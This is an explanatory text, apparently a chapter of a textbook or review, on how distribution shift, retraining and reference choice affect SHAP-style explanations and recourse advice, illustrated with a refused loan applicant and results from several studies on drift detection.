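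Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism but thinks that language models have removed the choice of an interpretable model in many fields, since no decision tree can read a letter. The paper proposes that a language model extract the facts from documents and a *Bayesian network*, a readable diagram of probabilities, draw the conclusion. The design is still a proposal, and Leonelli calls the translation from text to facts its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads an income of 35,000 as 85,000, the network will calculate correctly from a false figure. Lenders whose applications arrive as tables don't face this problem and can still choose an interpretable model.

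## What distribution shift does to an explanation

The refused applicant's contribution bars depend on the loan formula, her own record and the reference population, but not on whether people like her repay. A shift in the data can affect any of these four, so an explanation can fail in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Do the bars describe the model? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inputs mean (concept drift) | Lenders cut credit limits, so high utilisation stops being a sign of distress | Yes | The bars explain a prediction that is now wrong |
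| The reference population | Average utilisation rises from 30 to 55 | Yes, but the comparison may be with people who no longer apply | Her first reason depends on which year's average the bank uses |
| The range of the inputs | Someone applies with an income of 400, and nobody in the training data had more than 150 | Exact methods do; learned substitutes may not | The prediction is a guess, and the bars may misdescribe even that |
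| The model | The bank retrains it or raises the cut-off to 610 | Only the old model | The applicant follows the bank's advice and still can't get a loan |

### Exact explanations of wrong predictions

Suppose 30% of people with the refused applicant's record defaulted when the bank developed its formula, compared with 10% of people who scored 600. Then lenders across the country cut their customers' credit limits. Utilisation jumps even though nobody owes more, and many careful borrowers now have utilisation of 70. Only 8% of people with her record now default. The formula still gives them 530, the bank still refuses them, and the chart still shows −5, −50 and −35.

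A better attribution method wouldn't help. The Shapley formula uses only the model's scores for different sets of inputs, not outcomes. LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual searches have the same limitation because they also query only the model.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example from real loans. A tree ensemble trained on 1.1 million Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 scored loans from 2017 and 2018 without retraining. The ranking of features by SHAP value hardly changed between the two years, even though the share of borrowers flagged as likely to default who did so fell from 35% to 26%. The model still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, but the overall default rate had fallen from 23% to 16%, so more of the flagged borrowers repaid.

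Part of that fall may come from how the loans were sampled. Tiwari counted only loans that had ended in full repayment or default. The 2018 sample is a third the size of the 2017 one, probably because most 2018 loans were still running, and loans that end early may well differ from the rest.

The bank needs repayment outcomes to discover errors of this kind, and these take months or years to arrive. It never gets them for people it refuses, so wrongful refusals are especially hard to detect. To look for them, the bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, or check credit bureau data to see whether people it refused repaid loans from other lenders.

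Attributions can still help someone who knows what has changed. A clerk who has read about the cuts in credit limits might see −50 for utilisation and question it. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, cite a similar case from medicine. Experts who read an interpretable model found that it treated asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient was unlikely to die, and recognised that this pattern might not hold elsewhere. They could see from the model's structure what it relied on, but needed their own knowledge to see why that was a problem.

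### When the reference goes out of date

The cuts in credit limits also change the reference. Suppose average utilisation rises from 30 to 55, while the average applicant still has an income of 40 and no late payments. This new average applicant scores 595. Raising utilisation from 55 to the refused applicant's 70 lowers the score by 15 points without the late payment and by 35 with it, so utilisation now gets the average of the two, −25. The late payment still gets −35 and becomes her first reason, although her record, her score and the model have not changed.

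The next table adds the comparison with people who just pass. In this example, they used to have an income of 41 and utilisation of 50, as before, and now have an income of 45 and utilisation of 55.

| Reference | Starting score | Income | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant, old | 620 | −5 | −50 | −35 |
| Average applicant, new | 595 | −5 | −25 | −35 |
| Just-approved applicant, old | 601 | −6 | −30 | −35 |
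| Just-approved applicant, new | 600 | −10 | −25 | −35 |

The comparison with just-approved applicants changes less, because the cut-off keeps their scores near 600 even when the population shifts. Her gap from them stays at about 70 points, while her gap from the average shrinks from 90 to 65. How much of the 70 points is attributed to each feature can still change if people now reach 600 with a different mix of income and debt. The relative stability of this comparison is another reason to prefer just-approved applicants as the reference for refusal letters.

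There are good arguments for keeping an old reference. Two applicants with identical records get identical reasons even if they apply at different times, and −50 means the same thing on every chart. The old reference also keeps the shift visible. The typical new applicant gets −25 for utilisation compared with the old average, so a manager who looks through many charts will notice that utilisation has risen generally. American credit rules also permit an old reference.

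But the same −25 now appears on most charts, for approvals as well as refusals, so it does little to explain any particular decision. A label such as "compared with an average applicant" also becomes misleading, because a clerk will assume it means today's applicants.

Refreshing the reference corrects the label but can hide useful information. An applicant with utilisation of 55 now gets zero for utilisation, although lowering it to 30 would gain him 25 points. He might conclude from the chart that paying off debt wouldn't help.

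*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) compares a fixed reference population with a sliding one made up of recent applicants. The loans run from 2015 to 2024 but appear to be simulated, since the paper describes a "multi-year simulation" with simulated recessions and leaves tests on real bank data to future work. The model was a tree ensemble, retrained every year on all earlier years. Shivogo reports that the sliding reference gave the most consistent improvement in the stability of feature rankings. The size of the improvement is unclear because the rank correlation between consecutive years is given as about 0.89 for the adaptive methods, which is within the range of 0.758 to 0.912 for the fixed reference.

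Stability is also the wrong test for choosing a reference, because one that the bank never updates is perfectly stable even as it becomes out of date. If applicants have changed, an accurate comparison with current applicants has to change too.

Shivogo also tried adjusting each SHAP value according to how far that feature's distribution had shifted. Stability improved in some years and worsened in others. The adjusted values generally won't add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference value.

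A sensible compromise is for the bank to keep the reference fixed for a set period and replace it on a recorded date, ideally together with the model. If the bank updated the reference every day, two identical applicants could get different first reasons in the same week. Before each replacement, the bank can explain a few hundred recent cases with both the old and new references and count how many first reasons change.

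### Inputs outside the training range

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tree ensemble that gives the same scores for incomes between 20 and 150, the range in its training data. A decision tree splits cases at thresholds, so its output doesn't change above the highest one. An applicant with an income of 400, average utilisation and no late payments therefore scores 730, the same as if his income were 150. Compared with the average applicant, his exact Shapley values are +110 for income and zero for the other two inputs.

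These values correctly describe the ensemble. But the training data contained nobody like him, so the flat stretch reflects how trees work rather than anything the model learned about rich borrowers. A neural network might continue the upward trend or turn downwards, and exact Shapley values would describe either prediction just as accurately. The bank can show a warning when an input falls outside its training range. This check takes almost no time, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as an income of 145 with utilisation of 98.

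An amortised explainer adds another source of error, because it extrapolates too. Its training rewards accurate attributions only on the kind of cases it sees during training. Suppose it learned that each extra thousand of income adds a point, and continues that line beyond 150. For the applicant with an income of 400, it outputs +360, 0 and 0. FastSHAP then corrects the total by dividing the excess of 250 equally among the inputs:

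| | Income | Utilisation | Late payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values for the ensemble | +110 | 0 | 0 | +110 |
| Explainer before the correction | +360 | 0 | 0 | +360 |
| Explainer after the correction | +276.7 | −83.3 | −83.3 | +110 |

The chart now shows that a man lost 83 points for average utilisation and another 83 for a clean record. The total is still correct, so only a comparison with a slow, exact method would reveal the mistake. The bank should run that comparison on a random sample of live cases and on every case that triggers the range warning.

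Simple models that imitate complex ones can fail even when every input stays within its training range. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are always equal in the training data. The complex model answers yes when the second input is zero or more, while the imitation applies the same rule to the first. The two models agree on every training case, but if the inputs later become independent and each is negative half the time, they agree only half the time. The same could happen if a bank's model uses credit utilisation and a simple model explains its loan decisions by the share of an applicant's cards near their limit.

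Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this loss on three real datasets, each with groups from two places: defendants released on bail in two US states, students from two school districts, and patients from two Californian counties. They trained a neural network, built explanations of it from one group and tested them on the other. *Fidelity* here is the share of people for whom the explanation gives the same classification as the network. MUSE describes the whole network with a set of rules. ROPE is the researchers' own method, and the table uses its most accurate version.

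| Method | Bail: same group → other group | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

LIME lost 15% to 19% of its fidelity and SHAP 12% to 18%. For this test, the researchers picked a few representative people, fitted a local formula for each and applied the nearest formula to everyone else. The figures therefore measure how well old explanations carry over to new people, not how accurate a SHAP value is when computed afresh for a new applicant. They are most relevant to a bank that divides its customers into segments and stores one explanation for each.

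ROPE builds its explanations to withstand shifts. With *E* for the simple model, it solves

> Choose E to minimise the average over cases x of [ the largest error of E at x + δ, over all allowed changes δ ]

The error is the disagreement between *E* and the original model. An allowed change δ can alter each input only by a limited amount, and the total change is also limited. If two inputs are duplicates and *E* uses the wrong one, some δ will change only one of them and make *E* disagree with the model. Training therefore pushes *E* towards the input that the model uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the quantity in the formula is at most ε, the effects of a small change to one input on *E* and on the model differ by at most 2ε on average.

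An explanation can lose little fidelity when the data shift and still be poor. ROPE's simplest version, which uses one formula for everybody, had a fidelity of 0.57 in both districts of the student data. It would rank first in a comparison based only on loss of fidelity, even though it misclassified 43% of students.

### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data

Researchers have also applied deletion tests to unfamiliar data, and the raw scores turned out to be hard to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained classifiers on six sets of film, restaurant and product reviews. They tested each classifier on reviews from its own set and from two others. They had expected attributions to become less faithful on the other sets, but in many cases comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores rose. (They reversed the sufficiency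 score so that higher is better for both.)

They also scored randomly chosen words, which was their most useful step. The next table gives comprehensiveness, the effect of deleting the words rated most important, for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift passes differences from a reference back through the network, and scaled attention multiplies the network's attention weights by their gradients.

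| Reviews tested | Random words | DeepLift | DeepLift's lead over random | Scaled attention | Scaled attention's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's score rises from 0.16 to 0.23, but the score for random words rises just as much. The classifier may be easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, so that deleting almost any words weakens its answer. In some tests, random words did better than real methods. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments judged grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Scaled attention scored 0.51 and was the only method that consistently beat random words.

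Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it performs better than a random baseline. A bank can apply the same rule to loans by deleting each applicant's two highest-ranked inputs, then deleting two random ones instead, and comparing how far the model's score moves in each case.

The random-word baseline also matters when researchers try to improve faithfulness. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to resist small changes in their inputs and to pay attention to the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. On reviews of musical instruments, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.21 to 0.82, but the score for random words also rose, from 0.16 to 0.52. More than half of DeepLift's gain therefore can't be credited to better explanations. The training did help, though,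 because DeepLift's lead over random words grew from 0.05 to 0.30.

Raw scores can also hide an improvement. When Li and colleagues tested the instrument classifier on groceries, comprehensiveness for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.29 to 0.17 after the special training. The score for random words fell further, from 0.27 to 0.13, so Integrated Gradients' lead over random words doubled, though only from 0.02 to 0.04.

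Image tests have a similar problem. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, used a classifier of bird species. The *insertion* score reveals an image's regions in order of importance and averages the classifier's probability for its answer along the way, so higher is better. The *deletion* score removes the regions in the same order, so lower is better. For one established attribution method, the results were:

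| Images | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Birds from the same dataset | 0.684 | 0.065 |
| Birds from another dataset | 0.372 | 0.034 |
| Objects that are not animals | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| The original birds with noise and distortions | 0.142 | 0.025 |

Explanations were 46% to 85% worse on unfamiliar images by the insertion score, but better by the deletion score. Both scores average the classifier's probabilities, which are low throughout when the classifier has low confidence, so the changes may reflect lower confidence more than the quality of the explanations. Gupta and colleagues report no random baseline that could separate the two effects.

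Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues added a measure of the classifier's uncertainty to an existing method that selects image regions. With one way of dividing the images, the insertion score rose from 0.523 to 0.556 on the other birds and from 0.311 to 0.349 on the objects. However, when a bird classifier assigns a sweet pepper to a species, its answer is meaningless even if the explanation is good.

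### Stable averages and changing explanations

Organisations often monitor explanations by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many cases and ranking the features. Tiwari's rankings of 18 features for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.9959, which means that two pairs of adjacent features swapped places.

Over the same period, the distribution of utilisation moved much further from the training data. The *population stability index*, a common measure of such shifts, rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018. Zero means no change, and Shivogo treats anything above 0.25 as meaningful drift. An index of 0.33 would result, for example, if 50% of borrowers had utilisation above some level in the training data and 77% did later. The ranking could stay almost the same because the model was fixed and utilisation wasn't among its five most important features.

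A stable ranking is even weaker evidence that the explanations given to individual people have stayed the same. Suppose the bank refuses two applicants. Under the old model, utilisation lowers the first applicant's score by 50 points and a late payment lowers it by 10, while the second applicant loses 10 and 50. After retraining, the two applicants' figures are swapped. Each input still averages 30 points, so the ranking is unchanged, but both applicants get a new first reason for refusal. Taking absolute values can also hide a reversal of direction, since +20 and −20 count the same.

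Rare cases are particularly easy to miss. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) examined 21 months of synthetic card payments from the Sparkov dataset. About 0.5% of the payments are fraudulent, so a sample of 2,000 contains about ten frauds, whose explanations hardly affect the average. Wu therefore measured changes in the average SHAP values separately for fraudulent payments and for the 1% of payments with the highest scores. The distance in the table compares consecutive months and is zero when every feature keeps its share of the total. The rank correlation compares each month with the first.

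| Payments | Fixed model: average distance | Fixed model: lowest rank correlation | Retrained monthly: average distance | Retrained monthly: lowest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.82 | 0.074 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.061 | 0.72 |

With the fixed model, fraud explanations changed almost five times as much as those for all payments. Some of this difference is probably sampling noise, because there were only 258 to 592 fraudulent payments a month. When Wu reduced the sample of all payments from 2,000 to 1,000, the distance rose from 0.012 to 0.017. If the distance kept growing at that rate, a sample of 400 would give about 0.027, nearly half the figure for fraud. The remaining difference suggests a real effect, but Wu gives no confidence intervals and calls this part exploratory.

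The averages in the left half of the table moved because the payments changed, for example because fraudsters began to make different purchases. The model was fixed, and so was the reference, because Wu used path-dependent TreeSHAP. An identical payment would therefore have received identical attributions every month, so the left half also doesn't show that any individual explanation was unstable.

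Retraining can change the explanation of an identical payment. Across all payments, the lowest rank correlation was 0.97 with the fixed model and 0.71 with monthly retraining. At 0.71, about one pair of features in seven changed order. The early models had only a few months of data, so a bank that retrains on several years of data might see smaller changes.

The choice of measure also affects how stable the explanations look. Shivogo's yearly models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.991, where 1 means that all features keep the same relative importance. But the lowest rank correlation, 0.758, means that about 12% of feature pairs changed order. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few most important features, so changes lower down the ranking barely affect it. Yet a feature with low average importance can be the main reason for one applicant's refusal.

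| Study | Data | Model | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Real loans | Fixed | Average rankings in two years |
| Shivogo | Apparently simulated loans | Retrained yearly | Average importance in consecutive years |
| Wu | Synthetic card payments | Fixed and retrained monthly | Average importance by month, for three groups of payments |

None of the three compared explanations of the same case across model versions, though an applicant who reapplies with the same record would notice if the explanation changed.

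### Recourse after retraining

Utilisation and the late payment lowered the applicant's score the most under version 7 of the model, and they remain the reasons for that refusal even after the model is retrained. But they may no longer be a good guide to her next application.

Suppose the bank tells her that utilisation of 20 would have led to approval. She spends eight months paying off her card and reaches a score of exactly 600, but the bank has raised its cut-off to 610 and refuses her again. The advice could also fail with the old cut-off if the retrained formula subtracts 40 points for a late payment instead of 25, because she would then score 585.

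The closest counterfactual is the most fragile, because a search for the smallest sufficient change stops right at the cut-off. Aiming for a lower utilisation gives her a safety margin but means paying off more debt. Suppose retraining moves her score by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The distance below uses the scale from the section on counterfactuals, where 25 points of utilisation count as 1.

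| Utilisation she aims for | Score under the current model | Distance from 70 | Chance that the new model refuses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 610 | 2.4 | 16% |
| 0 | 620 | 2.8 | 2% |

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju showed in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) a trade-off between the effort recourse requires and the probability that a model update invalidates it. In their experiments, recourse from leading methods could fail after the model was updated with corrected data or with data from a later period or a different place.

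Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju responded in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) with a method called ROAR. It resembles ROPE, but prepares for changes in the model instead of the inputs. In simplified form, it solves

> Choose x′ to minimise [ the largest penalty for missing approval, over all allowed changes to the model ] + λ × d(x, x′)

Here *x*′ and *d* are the altered record and the distance, as before, and λ sets how much weight the distance gets. If the only change to the model we allow for is a rise in the cut-off to 610, she needs utilisation of 10. If the penalty for a late payment might also rise to 40, utilisation of 0 gives her a score of only 605, so she would need an income of 40 as well. Protecting her against still larger changes would make the advice harder to follow, and eventually impossible. The bank can choose a realistic range of changes by checking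 how far scores moved when it last retrained the model.

Limits on a neural network's weights can be a poor guide to that range, because the weights can change a great deal while the predictions stay almost the same. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), Hamman, Noorani and colleagues instead assume that predictions for realistic cases change little, and measure how consistently the model approves records close to the proposed one. Under their assumptions, a counterfactual that scores high enough on this measure remains valid with high probability.

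The bank could also accept the risk itself by promising to approve the applicant if she reaches utilisation of 20% within a year and nothing else in her record gets worse, whatever the new model's score. This would turn the counterfactual into recourse. If the new model would refuse her because of random variation in training, honouring the promise costs the bank little on average. If it would refuse her because borrowers like her now default more often, the bank will lose money on some of these loans, which is a good reason to set a time limit. A bank that makes no such promise should date its advice: "On 3 March, we would have approved your application with utilisation of 20%. Our criteria may change."

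## Comparing explanations over time: changed scores and drift alarms

The refused applicant pays off part of her card and applies again. Her utilisation has fallen from 70 to 60, and nothing else in her record has changed. The formula now gives her 560 instead of 530, still below the cut-off of 600. She will want to know what her repayments achieved, but a clerk who sees only today's bars can't tell her. In medicine, too, a change can matter more than a level. For example, a 50% risk of sepsis is good news if the patient's risk was 90% yesterday, but bad news if it was 10%.

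### Why the bar for an unchanged late payment moves

Both rows of bars below compare her with the original average applicant, who scores 620.

| | Income | Utilisation | Late payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | −5 | −50 | −35 | 530 |
| Second application | −5 | −30 | −25 | 560 |
| Difference | 0 | +20 | +10 | +30 |

The late payment is still on her record, but its bar has shrunk by 10 points because the 20-point joint penalty no longer applies at a utilisation of 60. Each bar had included half of that penalty, so utilisation's bar also improves by 10 points, and it improves by another 10 because utilisation itself is lower. Both charts are correct, but a clerk who compared them might wrongly tell her that the bank has become more lenient about late payments.

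A better display would show which fact changed: "Your score rose by 30 points because your utilisation fell from 70% to 60%. The fall added 10 points directly and removed a 20-point penalty for having both a late payment and utilisation above 60%."

The software can produce the first sentence by using her earlier application as the reference. Only utilisation differs between the two applications, so it gets the whole +30 and the other fields get zero. If several fields had changed, the Shapley rule would again divide any joint effect between them, but a field that stayed the same would always get zero. Her earlier application is therefore usually the best reference for explaining a changed score.

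### When the differences add up

Subtracting one chart from another gives differences that add up to the change in score if both charts use the same model and the same reference. In general, for attributions that add up to the gap from the reference:

> Sum of differences = change in score − change in starting score

Suppose the bank updates its average applicant between the two applications, so that average utilisation is now 55 and the starting score is 595. Her second chart then shows −5, −5 and −25. Compared with the first chart, the contribution from utilisation has risen by 45 points and the contribution from the late payment by 10, a total of 55, although her score rose by only 30. The extra 25 points come from the fall in the starting score. The bank can avoid this by recalculating the first chart with the new average applicant, which brings the differences back to +20 and +10.

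The differences are harder to interpret when the model has changed. Suppose version 8 of the formula subtracts 40 points for a late payment instead of 25, so she scores 545 on her second application. The differences are now 0, +20 and −5. They add up to the rise of 15, because the average applicant still scores 620, but they combine the effects of her repayments and the bank's new formula. To separate the two, the bank can score the stored inputs of her first application with version 8, which gives 515. The new formula lowered her score by 15 points, and her lower utilisation raised it by 30.

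Sampling methods can also give different explanations for an unchanged record. The two KernelSHAP runs described earlier scored income at −11.7 and +1.7 for the same application, so a chart of differences would show a gain of 13.4 points even though her record hadn't changed. Using the same random subsets on both dates prevents this for unchanged records.

### Turbine brake pads

People who maintain wind turbines may want to know why a model's prediction changed so much over a weekend. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) describes screens built at MIT to answer such questions for an energy company. The models are ensembles of decision trees that use 318 features to predict whether a turbine's brake pads will fail. Sending technicians up a turbine is risky and expensive, but repairing one after its brakes fail takes more time and money.

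One screen compares the same turbine on two dates, using the same model. It shows each feature's value on both dates and sorts the features by how much their SHAP contributions changed. In one example, the predicted probability of normal operation rose from 82.7% on 10 January 2020 to 88.2% on 30 January. The three contributions that changed most all reversed sign. A brake-pressure feature went from −0.259 to +0.043, a vibration feature from −0.189 to +0.063, and a feature for generation lost during stoppages from +0.035 to −0.230. A user who saw only the two probabilities would not have known about these changes, which partly cancelled out.

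Wang suggests investigating a case if a feature's contribution changes a lot while its value and the prediction hardly change. The case may still be fine, because an interaction with another field can change a contribution by itself, as with the applicant's late payment.

Another screen shows seven models side by side, all using the same data but each trained to look a different number of days ahead. On 10 January, the same turbine's probability of failure was 11.6% at five days, 43.9% at ten days and 16.0% at fifteen. The jump at ten days may come from how that model was trained rather than from the condition of the brake pads, so engineers shouldn't read the seven numbers as one continuous forecast. Wang had not yet studied the screens thoroughly with users, so it isn't known whether they improve maintenance decisions.

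### Comparing two versions of a model

Before the bank replaces version 7 with version 8, it can explain both versions' results for the same applicants and subtract one set of feature scores from the other. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) does this with a fixed baseline and a fixed class. The class is fixed because a factor that counts towards refusal counts against approval. If the software explained "refuse" for one version and "approve" for the other, the sign of every score would flip even if the model had barely changed.

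Hemmat and Fatemi compute attributions with a fast method called *occlusion*, which resets one feature at a time to the baseline and records how far the output falls. Occlusion values don't generally add up to the gap from the baseline, so they also measure how far the summed differences in attribution differ from the actual change in output. Suppose version 8 raises the joint penalty from 20 to 30, so the refused applicant loses 10 more points. Resetting her utilisation now restores 70 points instead of 60, and resetting her late payment restores 55 instead of 45. These differences total 20 points, 10 more than her score actually changed.

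Hemmat and Fatemi made 45 such comparisons across five types of model and three small standard datasets. In five comparisons, the ten most important features stayed the same and the differences matched the change in output exactly. These were mostly technical updates, such as a new search routine for finding the same nearest neighbours, so they test the software more than the method. For random forests, the attributions changed by a total of 36.2 on average, but the sum of the differences missed the change in output by 29.6. An error that large makes the differences a poor explanation of why the output changed. Exact Shapley values would avoid this error as long as the starting score stayed the same.

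### Detecting a shift in explanations

A manager wants to know whether this month's explanations, taken together, still look like those from when the bank built the model. A change in the distribution of a model's attributions is called *explanation shift*. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, detect it by training a second model to tell old explanations from new ones. At the bank, this would work as follows:

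1. Take 5,000 applications that the bank set aside when it built the model, and 5,000 recent ones.
2. Compute attributions for all of them, with the same model and the same reference.
3. Label each row of attributions "old" or "new".
4. Train a simple classifier on half of the rows to predict the label from the attributions alone.
5. Test it on the other half, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that the classifier rates a random new row as more likely to be new than a random old row.

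An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, so it has found no shift, while an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups completely. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, the classifier's coefficients show which inputs' attributions have changed.

Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression as the classifier because its coefficients are easy to interpret, but logistic regression mainly detects changes in averages. If utilisation used to contribute about zero for everyone and now contributes +30 for half of the applicants and −30 for the other half, the classifier's AUC will stay near 0.5. A tree ensemble would detect the change, though it would be harder to interpret.

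### Why attributions can reveal more than predictions

Mougan and colleagues prove that two cases with different predictions must have different attributions. A case's attributions add up to the gap between its prediction and a shared starting value, so identical attributions would mean identical predictions.

The same reasoning applies to populations. Each prediction is the sum of the starting value and its attributions, so the distribution of predictions can't change unless the distribution of attributions does. This proof depends on a fixed reference. Suppose nobody has a late payment, everyone's utilisation rises by 10, and the bank updates its average applicant to match. Every score then falls by 10, but the attributions stay the same.

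Attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions doesn't. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs. In the old data, the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, they swap ranges. The sum has the same distribution in both, a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2. (The paper wrongly describes it as uniform, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Measured from the old averages, each input used to contribute between −0.5 and +0.5. Now the first contributes between +0.5 and +1.5, and the second between −1.5 and −0.5. A classifier could separate the old and new attributions perfectly, although the predictions have the same distribution.

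The table applies these ideas to the loan formula, assuming that the bank has enough cases and a suitable classifier.

| What changes | Each input, checked separately | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field in the file that the model doesn't use | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Incomes and utilisation both fall by 20, among people with no late payments | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
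| Late payments and high utilisation occur together more often, but each is as common as before | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| People with the same records default more often | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Mougan and colleagues simulated a change like the one in the third row. Their model had learned to multiply two inputs, and the correlation between the inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each period, tests of the attributions detected the change with near certainty, but tests of the separate inputs missed it. Mougan and colleagues make the same claim about linear models, but it holds only for conditional Shapley values. With interventional values, an input's contribution in a linear model depends on that input alone.

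### Detection results

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares the detector with other measures. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. Another, on US income data, gradually added people from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The table shows how closely each measure followed the true size of the shift. A value of 1 means the measure rose exactly in step with the shift.

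| Measure | Correlation between inputs | New group, tree ensemble | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Statistical test of the inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

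The attribution classifier did well throughout, but the distance between predictions did nearly as well and requires no attributions. Even a plain test of the inputs detected the new group's arrival. The input classifier's low score of 0.18 may reflect the classifier's limits more than the inputs, because a logistic regression can't represent a change in correlation. These figures also don't show how often each measure would raise a false alarm. The stronger argument for monitoring attributions is that they can help identify which inputs are behind a change in the model's behaviour.

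In a test on census data, Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 data from California and applied them to 2018 data from each state. For a model of income, explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of people's place of birth. For a model of commuting time, they changed most in Kansas. Whether a population is unusual can therefore depend on the model. The details are less certain, because the 2023 paper had reported the largest change for commuting time in Puerto Rico as well.

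### Explaining a change in the average score

A manager may notice a shift in the average score before looking at any attributions. An earlier paper, *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* by Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, attributes such shifts to input features and data points. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), written at J.P. Morgan, attributes them to changes in the make-up of the population, such as a change in the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000.

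The method takes its subgroups from a decision tree. Suppose a small tree first splits applicants by whether their utilisation is above 60. It predicts a score of 620 for applicants at 60 or below. It splits the rest by late payments, predicting 570 for those without one and 520 for those with one. Last year, 20% of applicants had utilisation above 60, and 25% of those had a late payment. This year, the shares are 40% and 50%.

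| Share with utilisation above 60 | Share of those with a late payment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (old) | 25% (old) | 607.5 |
| 40% (new) | 25% (old) | 595 |
| 20% (old) | 50% (new) | 605 |
| 40% (new) | 50% (new) | 590 |

The average has fallen by 17.5 points. The growth in high utilisation lowers the average by 12.5 points if applied first and by 15 if applied second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, −13.75. The rise in late payments among these applicants accounts for the remaining −3.75. Bewley and colleagues use shares *within* a subgroup because each can change independently. Shares of the whole population must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others, and the result would depend on which ones were lowered.

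A single tree explains only part of a shift in an ensemble's average prediction. The ensemble's average prediction may also have changed within each of the tree's leaves, and the method reports the effect of this as "unexplained". It analyses every tree in the ensemble and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained share. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% across the trees. For neural networks, the method grows a separate tree designed to leave little unexplained. On a diabetes dataset, this tree left 8.1% of the shift unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary imitation tree.

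Bewley and colleagues tested 250 shifts between US states and years, and the unexplained share averaged less than 6% for every type of model. That is a good result, but two trees in the same forest might explain the same shift equally well with different subgroups. Changes inside the leaves can also cancel out, so the unexplained share can understate them.

### Setting an alarm

The bank can turn any of these measures into an alarm by choosing a threshold. The ranking measure that Mougan Navarro tested uses *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), a score best known from judging search results. Suppose the average sizes of the attributions in the old data were 30 for utilisation, 20 for late payments and 10 for income. NDCG multiplies each of these values by a weight that depends on the feature's rank in the *new* data. The weights are 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for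 third. It then adds the results and divides the sum by the same sum calculated with the old ranks.

If late payments overtake utilisation, NDCG is (20 + 18.9 + 5) / 47.6, or 0.92. If income moves to the top, followed by late payments and then utilisation, it is 0.79. An alarm that triggers below 0.90 would catch only the second change, although the first could give many applicants a new main reason for refusal. If every attribution doubled, the order would stay the same and NDCG would remain at 1. Mougan Navarro found this measure unstable and blamed its reliance on rankings, which don't show how far the values have moved.

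If the bank tests 20 inputs separately every day and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, it can expect one false alarm a day. A classifier that uses all the attributions needs only one test. The bank can run this classifier on pairs of past months in which the model worked well, and set the alarm threshold above nearly all of the resulting AUCs. Statistical significance is a poor basis for the threshold, because with enough applications even an AUC of 0.51 is significant.

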